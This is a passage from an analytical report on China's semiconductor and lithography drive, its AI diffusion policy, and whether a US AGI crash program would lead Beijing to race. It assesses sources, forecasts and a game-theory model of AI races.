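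Most of this account comes from two anonymous people, though others confirmed parts of it. Chinese authorities did not comment. The Global Times, a Party-aligned newspaper, told Reuters not to be anxious about Chinese progress and complained about its unnamed sources, but Asia Times noticed that the newspaper never denied the laboratory's existence. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His statement supports the existence of a national effort, but not the details of the Shenzhen machine.

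Other teams are working on the light source, which produces the ultraviolet beam. Asia Times, drawing on Chinese media, describes one team under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, and another under Zhao Yongpeng at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Both use solid-state lasers, which Chinese industry already makes well, instead of the carbon dioxide lasers in ASML's machines. Lin's group reported converting 3.42 percent of the laser energy into usable light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5 percent. The Harbin system, which adds an electrical discharge, reportedly reaches about 100 watts, while ASML's can deliver close to 600. The Harbin design is also hard to scale up. Pursuing two approaches at once resembles the parallel work on uranium and plutonium for the atomic bomb, though no public evidence connects Lin to the Shenzhen laboratory.

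### What had changed by late 2026

China made its clearest progress in deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan in registered capital. It has absorbed teams from SMEE, China's established lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, a startup with ties to Huawei. Aishengna planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

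Aishengna delivered its first five lithography machines to factories for testing, reportedly with guidance from State Council-level experts, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). The company brings rival teams together under central supervision, which is a fairly pure form of the whole-nation method. But James compares its five machines a year with ASML's 130. Some critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries from Chinese suppliers have held back production, according to a Slashdot summary of reporting by The Information. JP Morgan analysts quoted by Potkin warned that building a handful of machines is very different from supplying ones that work reliably over thousands of production runs.

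China has made less progress on EUV lithography. In October 2026, the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that it had an output of 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production. Experts quoted by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could develop a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, the South Korean engineer Ahn Jin-ho, suspected that the publicity was meant partly to persuade Washington that controls were pointless. He recalled that a Chinese DUV machine had been celebrated a few years earlier, but he had never heard of it reaching mass production. Another expert, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-backed projects were under pressure to show results and attract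 more money.

Forecasts depend on what counts as success. Low and colleagues use ASML's history as a baseline and expect large-scale commercial production with Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s, and with Chinese DUV machines capable of making 7-nanometer chips in the mid-2030s. (Chip generations are named in nanometers, and lower numbers mean denser chips.) The Shenzhen team's 2030 estimate is for working chips from a prototype, so both forecasts could be right. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, and commercial chips followed in 2019. At that pace, a prototype finished in 2025 would lead to commercial chips around 2043.

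China could develop EUV faster than ASML did. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that commercial EUV already exists, "so they aren't starting from zero." But China could also be slower, because ASML, unlike China, could buy the world's best mirrors from Zeiss while it was learning. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for EUV. The mid-2030s may be too late a guess for DUV after the July deliveries, but those machines are for 28-nanometer production, far from the 7-nanometer milestone.

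### Failures and shortages

China's chip drive also attracted people who knew little about making chips. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, founded in 2017, promised a factory costing about 128 billion yuan, close to the size of the Big Fund's first phase, and hired a former TSMC executive to run it. The money ran out, the local government took over in 2020, and the company dismissed its staff early the next year without ever starting production. Tsinghua Unigroup, a much more serious state-backed group that had built up the memory maker YMTC, borrowed heavily and defaulted on its bonds in November 2020. In 2025 a Chinese court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes.

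In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments. Beijing responded to the corruption by replacing people but kept the policy, and in 2024 it raised money for the fund's largest phase yet.

Money also went into too many similar companies. In March 2026 the heads of three leading chip firms, including YMTC and the equipment maker Naura, joined research institutes in an article asking the government for a coordinated national effort on lithography in 2026–2030, as Pan and Chen reported. The lead author was Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC. The article called the sector "small, scattered and weak" and past measures poorly targeted, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. The firms had an interest in the outcome, since established companies tend to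 gain when the government consolidates an industry. But their complaint is hard to dismiss, because twelve years after the Big Fund began, some of its natural beneficiaries were still asking for the concentration of resources that the whole-nation system is supposed to provide.

Eight months later little had changed. An industry association official said in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that dozens of domestic firms were making equipment for every step of chip production, with no major differences between their products. According to the article, the US-led restrictions sped up the industry's growth, and the rush of new firms caused the overcrowding. In September 2026 the government made "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority of its plan for electronics manufacturing. Analysts in Global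 Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) read this as a move away from piecemeal fixes.

The shortages have also continued. The people who spoke to Reuters said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. China's most advanced production is still at 7 nanometers, which TSMC began making in 2018, while TSMC now makes 2-nanometer chips. Chinese AI researchers say the lack of chipmaking machines is one of the main constraints on their companies, according to The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance*. Huawei tries to compensate with new chip designs and improvements to whole systems. Advanced packaging, which joins several chips together, also helps, but Zeiss says it cannot fully replace EUV (Kuo, 2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*). Zeiss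 has a stake in that view because it supplies ASML, but China's spending on EUV suggests that Beijing agrees.

### What carries over to an AGI program

Beijing can move money and change institutions within a year or two of a shock, but results take longer. About six years passed between the start of the recruitment drive and a prototype that makes light, and commercial machines are probably another decade away. An AGI program might produce results sooner, because software doesn't require precision parts such as Zeiss's mirrors, but it would need large numbers of the chips that this effort has so far failed to supply.

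China's persistence with chips carries over better to AGI. Its leaders kept going through bankruptcies, missed targets, arrests at the national chip fund and American offers to resume some sales. If they started an AGI program, a few disappointing years would probably not end it. They would also waste a lot, especially if every province wanted an AGI company as many had wanted a chip factory.

Whether China would start an AGI crash program is a separate question. Losing access to chips hurt Chinese companies immediately. Huawei lacked processors for its phones, and engineers knew exactly which products they had to replace. Those replacements would also be useful whatever Washington did next. If the United States announced that it was racing to AGI, no Chinese company would immediately lose anything, and Beijing would still have to decide whether the goal was even achievable. The chip response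 also built on an existing policy, fund and target. A comparable response to a US AGI program would be more plausible if Beijing had already made AGI a goal.

A US AGI crash program and tighter export controls could arrive together, because a US government that believed it was in a decisive race would have a strong motive to restrict chips further. China's response to earlier chip restrictions gives good reason to expect a determined response to new ones, most likely a larger effort to make chips, but much less reason to expect a race to AGI.

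## Is China now pursuing AGI or the spread of AI through its economy?

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about spreading existing AI through industry, public services and daily life. They mention AGI as something to explore and set no deadline. But several leading Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI, and some analysts believe the state already wants it too.

### The AI Plus plan and its results

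The State Council (2025) set out the main policy for spreading AI through the economy in its "AI Plus" plan that August. The plan covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Much of it concerns practical uses, such as crop breeding, virtual teachers, elder care, disaster prevention and government paperwork. The plan aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and reach 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is meant to have fully entered the age of the "intelligent economy".

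Outsiders would struggle to check whether China has met these targets, because the plan doesn't define the penetration rate. Its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and home appliances with AI built in, so much of the increase may come just from consumers replacing old devices. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati treats the numbers as signals of where Beijing expects officials and companies to put their effort.

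The plan's passage on AI models is much less specific. It supports basic research, "multi-path technology exploration" and more efficient training methods, but sets no capability target for models and does not mention AGI. The plan does recommend "unconventional approaches" in one place, for training leading AI specialists.

Later plans give details for particular industries. The manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), promotes the use of three to five general-purpose large models in factories. It also aims for 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects by 2027, according to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*. Local subsidies show similar priorities. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times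 as much for a product that manufacturers or heavy industry can use.

Beijing also wants to supervise the AI it spreads. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), written before a meeting between Trump and Xi, reports that Chinese officials are concentrating on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

On December 1, 2026, Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported that AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had passed 80 percent, according to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. This figure covers industries, while China's 2027 target covers devices and agents, so it doesn't show that China has met the target early. Xinhua doesn't explain how much AI a business must use to count, so a factory with one AI camera might be counted the same as one run largely by agents.

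More than 30 national pilot bases now let companies test AI applications before they buy, and the planning agency's next priorities are mining, work at heights and emergency response. An economist quoted by Xinhua warned against rushing AI into schools, hospitals and public administration. It is harder to tell whether this activity makes the economy more productive. Arcesati would prefer figures on output per worker in each industry, and notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

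### One phrase in the Five-Year Plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert commentaries. The plan mentions AGI in only one clause, after a list of technologies to encourage: multimodal AI, which handles images and sound as well as text; agents; embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines; and swarm intelligence, in which many agents cooperate. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the clause reads "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI."

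The plan uses the language of a crash program for its chip drive. It promises "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list, which consists mostly of things a foreign government could withhold. It appears in the next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the plan calls for stronger "strategic technology deployment". Chips and basic software would help anyone trying to build AGI, so the plan does support some of the groundwork.

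Two other passages in the plan could matter more than they first appear to. One calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", which a company could use to train frontier models, though a feasibility study does not commit anyone to building them. The other promises to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It appears under brain science in a box of frontier science projects that also includes polar exploration and asteroid defense. This is the plan's most direct commitment to build something general, but few commentators discuss it, perhaps because most AI companies are pursuing a different approach.

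The phrase usually translated as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can also mean general-purpose AI, a much more modest aim. Johanna Costigan prefers the second translation in the DigiChina collection. She points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's priorities, doesn't use the phrase. She concludes that Beijing considers the idea worth researching but not urgent.

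Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, translates the same phrase as "Artificial General Intelligence". She argues that the phrase could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" in 2017, but that the new plan mentions general-purpose large models separately in the next sentence, so the two terms must now mean different things. This is reasonable, although both terms use the same Chinese adjective, which gives Costigan's reading some support. Qian's reading is probably closer to what the drafters meant, because by 2026 Chinese researchers and companies routinely used the phrase for human-level AI. Even so, the government promised only to explore AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested but not convinced that AGI is near and will change everything.

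### The case that the state already wants AGI

Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, he describes AGI as a top-priority project of the Party's planning system and traces it through eight years of official documents. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed theories of general AI as a research aim. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a key lever in technological competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the world, he told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. That June the industry ministry told its officials to plan for both general-purpose and industry-specific models, and AI Plus followed in August.

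The documents show that Chinese leaders consider AI extremely important, but Johnson has to infer that they were aiming at AGI. He writes that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and that the 2025 speech was a tacit endorsement. By this standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as a policy for AGI. Xi's 2025 speech also has a simpler explanation. MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi* describes it as a call for nationwide mobilization to achieve self-reliance in AI, which fits the chip drive at least as well as it fits a pursuit of AGI.

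Johnson is also inconsistent about the crucial phrase. He says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use it, but it appears in a line he quotes from the 2017 plan. In his favor, the phrase appeared in the Five-Year Plan five months after he published, as his argument might have led readers to expect.

Local governments have been more open about pursuing AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing helped found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with support from the science and education ministries. Its director, Zhu Songchun, previously worked at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" that included shared computing and training data. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and attracted more than 300 teams to a contest. Inner Mongolia also held a contest, and in April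 2025 Shanghai invited projects in five branches of AGI research.

Some of this is serious research, but some is ordinary industrial policy labeled as AGI. The contests in Anhui and Inner Mongolia were for *applications* of general AI, and Anhui offered some winners large subsidies if they set up in the province. American Affairs explains that local officials earn promotion through visible achievements in fields that Beijing favors, which gives them a good reason to label projects such as business parks "AGI". Xi complained in July 2025 that every province seemed to be investing in AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether they all had to. He may have wanted less spending on AI, or the same spending in fewer places. The second would be compatible with a later national program.

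### The experiment in Wuhan

The best-documented state-backed AGI project is in Wuhan, in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET report, describes it as a possible alternative route to AGI. Its developers want AI to learn by working in a real city, whereas American companies have mostly trained ever larger models on text and other stored data.

In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced the Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform, which was meant to bring AI into the city's factories, laboratories and shops. The platform is built around an AI computing center that reportedly served 300 companies by September 2024. The center also hosts Zidong Taichu, a multimodal model that the institute and Huawei developed with a local laboratory.

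The other part is a "large-scale social simulator", developed by a Wuhan institute that Peking University helped set up in November 2022 and where Zhu is chief scientist. The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services to build a virtual society, which BIGAI's developers say contains millions of people. Officials could use it to test a policy before adopting it, follow the movement of crowds or get early warning of trouble. Zhu announced version 1.0 in October 2024.

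The developers theorize that repeating a cycle will lead to AGI: AI improves the city's services, the services produce new information about how people and machines behave, and the AI learns from it and improves the services further. Hannas and colleagues expect Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds or looks promising, since national technology projects in China often begin as local demonstrations.

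Wuhan is good evidence that state institutions are paying people to pursue AGI and that they mean human-like intelligence by it, but it is weak evidence that China is getting close. Hannas and colleagues present plans and user numbers, but no test in which the AI became more generally intelligent because of its work in the city. The computing center is also small, with a capacity in September 2024 of 400 petaflops, a measure of calculations per second. That equals about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the rate American Affairs uses to convert another Chinese hub's capacity, or a few hundred at a more generous rate. The same article's figures imply that a single Memphis data center belonging to the American company xAI has the equivalent of nearly 200,000. A government interested in social control would want the simulator's practical uses anyway, so Beijing could fund it generously without believing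 the theory about AGI.

### What the companies want

Chinese companies are much more direct about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek describes itself as dedicated to making AGI a reality, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it is betting on three routes: mathematics and coding, multimodal AI, and natural language. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The heads of two Beijing startups, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), have said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a summit called AGI-Next, where leading researchers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent also spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

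Some of this is marketing. Zhipu's chief executive talked about his path to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype. She advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to first ask what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

The companies' actions are better evidence. MiniMax, which its Chinese competitors consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither called this recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, although that is roughly what it was. By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training",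 according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post. The writer's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Wu is an obvious exception.

Not everyone in Chinese industry agrees. Ren Zhengfei of Huawei contrasts China's focus on practical problems with American interest in philosophical questions about superhuman existence. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone is more important than chasing AGI.

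The state strongly influences all these companies without telling them which models to build. Charles Sun explains in the DigiChina collection that the state makes its own priorities the cheapest option. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and some data centers that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the Five-Year Plan was finished, because public contracts practically required it.

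AGI research in China can receive public money and a hearing from top leaders without any decision by them to pursue AGI, so it is easy to mistake a laboratory's ambition for the state's. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively so that their AGI research qualifies as work on agents or on AI for science. In April 2025, a professor who thinks AGI must learn from the physical world briefed the Politburo.

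### Whether diffusion leads to AGI

Johnson thinks it is a mistake to separate the two aims. He argues that diffusion earns money and political support, which sustain frontier research, and that the research gives China technology nobody can take away. Wu argues that stored data contains only what people have already expressed, so to surpass people, AI must act in the world and learn from the results. Every robot in China's many factories would then be a source of training data.

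The connection is strongest in software. Companies will pay for coding agents, which also help build the next model, so MiniMax doesn't have to choose between selling agents and doing research. Alibaba can also spend its income from cloud computing on better models. It has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips and serves more than 400 clients from clusters that use them. But for now, the losses at many Chinese AI companies suggest that investors are paying for much of the research.

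Wu's argument about physical data has less support. Robots need experience of the physical world, but it is much less clear that data from a coal mine would help a model reason about law or chemistry. Recent progress toward AI that can do research has come largely from training on code and mathematics. Qian expects the physical cycle to be far slower than the software one.

Diffusion and frontier research also compete for the same scarce chips and engineers. A chip running a model for a hospital cannot train a new one at the same time. In the Five-Year Plan, the government promises cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies, which is sensible for diffusion but would be an odd priority if it wanted to concentrate its chips on one enormous training run. Its plans also contain targets for adoption but none for what models should be able to do. If the leadership regarded the two aims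 as equal, there would probably be at least one.

Diffusion is therefore likely to bring China somewhat closer to AGI, mainly through coding agents and cloud income, but Beijing may not have chosen it for this reason. American Affairs describes diffusion as a sincere bet that most of the benefits of AI will go to the countries that use it best. A government that believed this would adopt much the same policies whether or not it expected AGI.

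### The position in late 2026

Published plans can't rule out a secret AGI program. China has hidden such projects before, including the atomic bomb and the Shenzhen chip laboratory. But Beijing had said publicly for years that it wanted independence in semiconductors, even though it kept the laboratory secret, and it has announced no similar goal for AGI.

The openness of Chinese models is some evidence against a secret program that involves the leading companies. At the 2026 World AI Conference Xi again praised open source, and the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A government that considered these models the key to a decisive contest would have good reason to stop companies from giving them away. But press reports at the time indicated that Beijing was considering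 export restrictions on its most advanced models. Openness can also be a way to compete. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di likens it to Mao's tactic of surrounding the cities from the countryside, because it draws in foreign developers and poorer countries.

Spreading AI through the economy is almost certainly the state's working policy, since the targets, most of the visible incentives and the official progress reports all concern it. State institutions also clearly fund some research whose leaders are trying to build AGI. The top leadership probably sees AGI as a long-term possibility that it should keep open, and American Affairs likewise judges that Beijing has not yet settled on a single approach to AI. Johnson's stronger claim, that AGI is already a top national priority, is unlikely to be true, though it is more plausible than it was before the Five-Year Plan. In November 2026 the Party's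 theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Some people in the Party's official circles evidently take very advanced AI seriously, but the warning is little evidence that they are racing to build it.

The companies' ambitions are easier to judge. DeepSeek very probably means what it says about AGI, and Zhipu and Moonshot probably do too. Alibaba's intentions are less clear because talk of superintelligence also helps it sell cloud computing. None of them needs a national program to keep trying, and several teams would already be working on AGI if Beijing ever wanted such a program.

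## Would a US crash program lead Beijing to start its own?

China has companies and laboratories that could staff an AGI program, but its leaders have not made AGI a national goal. Some analysts think an American crash program would change that. They expect its announcement to persuade Chinese leaders that AGI can be built fairly soon and that the first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage. The leaders would then fear that China could never catch up once it fell behind, and they would mobilize, because the Party has done so before and knows how.

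### How strong each step is

A US announcement would show Chinese leaders that well-informed Americans were willing to bet on AGI, but it would be weak evidence that AGI is possible, because governments sometimes announce programs that fail. The size of the bet would matter. The USCC's 2024 proposal was a small one. According to Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the short recommendation was the most detailed statement of the policy anywhere in the commission's report. A program with a large budget, a deadline and first claim on chips and power equipment would be far more persuasive.

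US rhetoric alone doesn't seem to have been enough to make Beijing race for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first.

Believing that AGI would be decisive requires more than believing that it is possible. According to Katzke and Futerman (2024) in *The Manhattan Trap*, military capability would have to leap so quickly that rivals had no time to respond, and the new system would have to overcome existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. They think superintelligence could meet these conditions. AGI might not, because a country could gain an advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it had not led in developing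 it. A Chinese leader could therefore accept that AGI was coming and still consider diffusion the right policy.

There is little evidence that Chinese leaders see AGI as decisive. On a podcast from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sihao Huang imagined a Chinese decision-maker who concludes that an American breakthrough would make the United States dominant forever. This was a thought experiment, and nobody has reported a leader saying it in private. The people who might brief such a leader may not think this way either. *Mandate of AI*, which draws on a nine-day field trip in China in spring 2026, describes meeting many AI researchers who were absorbed in the technology itself and did not seem to feel the responsibility for humanity's fate that their counterparts in Silicon Valley often feel.

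China's history also gives weak support to the fear of falling permanently behind. China built its nuclear weapons and its first satellite after other countries did, and it has since caught up in many industries. Its leaders therefore have some reason to think that China could survive coming second. But they also have reason to worry, because the United States is now trying to keep China behind with chip controls.

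The Party's ability to mobilize is much better established, as its nuclear and chip programs show. Even so, calling something a national project doesn't guarantee a concentrated effort. In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the arguments about AGI in China as a debate between a believer and a skeptic. The skeptic's best example is an earlier AI "megaproject" that got only $300 million from Beijing and ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

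### What Todd heard in China

The most direct support for the prediction comes from *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" Could Backfire* (2024), Benjamin Todd's notes from conversations during a two-week trip to China. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, found considerable technical skill there but much less money and political will. When he asked what might make China take AGI seriously, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that the fastest way would be a high-profile AI project led by the US government, especially if its explicit goal was American dominance.

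Todd concluded that calls for an American Manhattan Project could easily defeat their own purpose. Anyone who wanted to preserve the US lead would do better to keep quiet and hope the situation lasted. He thought that if Washington went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export controls.

The suggestion is sensible, since officials are more likely to notice another government's project than a company's. But it was a guess, and most of the people Todd asked did not offer one. A foreign visitor on a two-week trip is also unlikely to meet anyone who would make the decision. Todd's notes show that some informed people in China consider the prediction plausible, but they don't show that the Politburo would respond that way.

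The Genesis Mission was a partial test of this question. It was a high-profile, government-led program whose stated aims included American technological dominance, and a year later China had announced no AGI crash program. But Genesis is a program for using AI in science, so a Chinese reader who understood it had little reason to panic.

### Gwern's argument

On the day the USCC made its recommendation, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticized it in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely searched the commission's nearly 800-page report and found that it mentioned AGI only in the sections recommending an American race. He compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, though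 the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered with a long comment that became better known than many formal papers on the subject. Gwern described China as a fast follower, a country that lets others prove a technology and then copies it quickly and cheaply. On this account, China was not racing to build AGI. It would let the Americans spend their money on it, then sell copies for less, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did to Tesla.

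In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would gain by winning. Suppose it builds AGI a year or two before China and shows it off. Xi realizes his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China starts its own race. It now knows that AGI is possible, and it can borrow, steal or imitate the American system. During its lead, Washington could try to cripple Chinese programs by hacking, ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy faster economic growth. Gwern doubts that advocates of a race have chosen any of these options, or that a US government would carry out the more drastic ones.

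This is a strong objection to racing, but it supports a different prediction from Todd's. In Gwern's scenario, Xi reacts to a working AGI, while in Todd's notes a US government project is enough to prompt a reaction. Those two events could be several years apart, and the history of the bomb fits Gwern's version better. Beijing might therefore do little at first in response to a US announcement, then much more if the US built AGI.

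### What Hsu actually said

Gwern's comment that China was not racing relied on a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University who had just spent several weeks in China. Larks (2024) reposted the comment on a forum under the title *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. A forum user called 1a3orn objected that the comment was a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu's remarks, and the podcast transcript supports that objection.

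Hsu used the word "mafia" about academic careers in China, chiefly in his own field of theoretical physics. Promotion there depends on counts of papers and citations, and senior professors push their former students ahead of others. He thought this held back deep conceptual work but not applied science or large experiments, and he said the same habits were spreading in the West. Gwern described Hsu's view more broadly, writing that Hsu considered Chinese scientific culture "mafia"-like and hostile to daring research.

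The more important error concerns AI. Hsu said several times that people in China felt a "quiet confidence". His contacts were confident that China would do the AI training it needed and would not fall far behind in the race for AGI or superintelligence, but Gwern explained the phrase as apathy and a belief that China could catch up later. Hsu also described national plans to build data centers, produce the chips for them and supply the power. Nothing in the transcript supports Gwern's claims that China had no interest in an AI race, or that nobody would spend a billion dollars on a training run without approval from the top.

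Hsu later clarified his position, writing that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier in AI, including AGI and superintelligence. He added that China had fewer "visionaries" than the United States, and certainly few in top government posts. Gwern has said they do not hold this view of Chinese AI too strongly and know no Mandarin.

Hsu's account has weaknesses too. He is openly enthusiastic about China, and he told listeners that much of what he had learned was confidential, so nobody can check it. But if he is right, Beijing was paying more attention to AGI in 2024 than Gwern suggested, and an American announcement would change less. Hsu also said that US chip controls had caused a "coalescence of effort" in the Chinese industry, which supports the prediction of a matching program because such a program would require roughly that. Gwern's question about what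 winning would achieve does not depend on Hsu's account.

### The logic of racing

Katzke and Futerman argue against an American race to superintelligence using the same assumptions that are used to justify it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They then ask how two such governments would behave.

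People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma. Both sides would prefer that nobody raced, because a race could end in war, in loss of control over the AI or in dictatorship at home. Each side races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with invented payoffs: each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in the paper has the last two numbers the wrong way round by the usual convention, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.)

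Their numbers can be used to calculate how much trust Beijing would need. Let *p* be Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to China on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent, so China should restrain itself even if it thinks the United States will probably race. A declared crash program would push *p* close to zero, making racing the better choice. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and ordinary suspicion might be enough to make China race even without an announcement.

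The model supports the prediction that China would start a matching program, but only if Beijing already believes superintelligence would be decisive. If Beijing has not grasped the importance of superintelligence, it isn't racing, and the United States lacks its main reason to race. An American program begun at that point could prompt China to start racing.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with less formal reasoning. They think China may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is underway takes hold. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the only source they cite for it is a 2024 magazine essay. They also say policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which would make a race less likely. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which is odd for a government in a decisive race.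 Chinese leaders might well take an American announcement less seriously as a result.

### Chinese reactions to the American proposals

Two Chinese specialists have written about the American proposals for readers abroad. Neither recommends a crash program for AGI.

The first, an expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, discussed the USCC's recommendation in Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). He saw it as a "call to action for other nations to prioritize technological innovation", and as a lesson in concentrating people, materials and money on major challenges. That lesson is close to the doctrine of the whole-nation system, and it shows how easily a Chinese official could use an American program to argue for a Chinese one. But the article describes AGI as a source of automation, better decisions and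 industrial growth. It doesn't warn that the first country to build AGI would rule the others, and its advice is about innovation in general.

A year later, Li (2025) rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project in *America's Genesis Mission*. Li Yan directs technology and cybersecurity studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Li argues that the atomic bomb was a single breakthrough with a clear wartime goal, whereas AI develops through continual changes in data, algorithms and computing power, and is valuable because many parts of society can use it. Li thinks that the US, in planning a central national platform for AI, probably underestimates how decentralized innovation is, and describes the competition as a "protracted war". Li also expects Genesis to suffer from cuts to research funding, a shortage of electricity and the difficulty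 of getting agencies and companies to share data.

If Chinese leaders agreed with Li, they would respond to an American crash program by continuing their own long-term plans. But Li has a motive to belittle an American project, and articles written for foreigners are a poor guide to secret advice. The two reactions were also to a proposal without a budget and a program that is not about AGI. Experts in Chinese state institutes did not panic on those occasions, but a real crash program would give them more reason to.

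### The science network of December 2025

On December 23, 2025, a month after Trump signed the Genesis order, China launched an AI agent that can run scientific research on the country's supercomputers. The headline of *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a South China Morning Post article reprinted in The Star, described the agent as China's way to "take on" Genesis. If that description were accurate, the agent would be the closest example yet of a Chinese program started in response to an American one.

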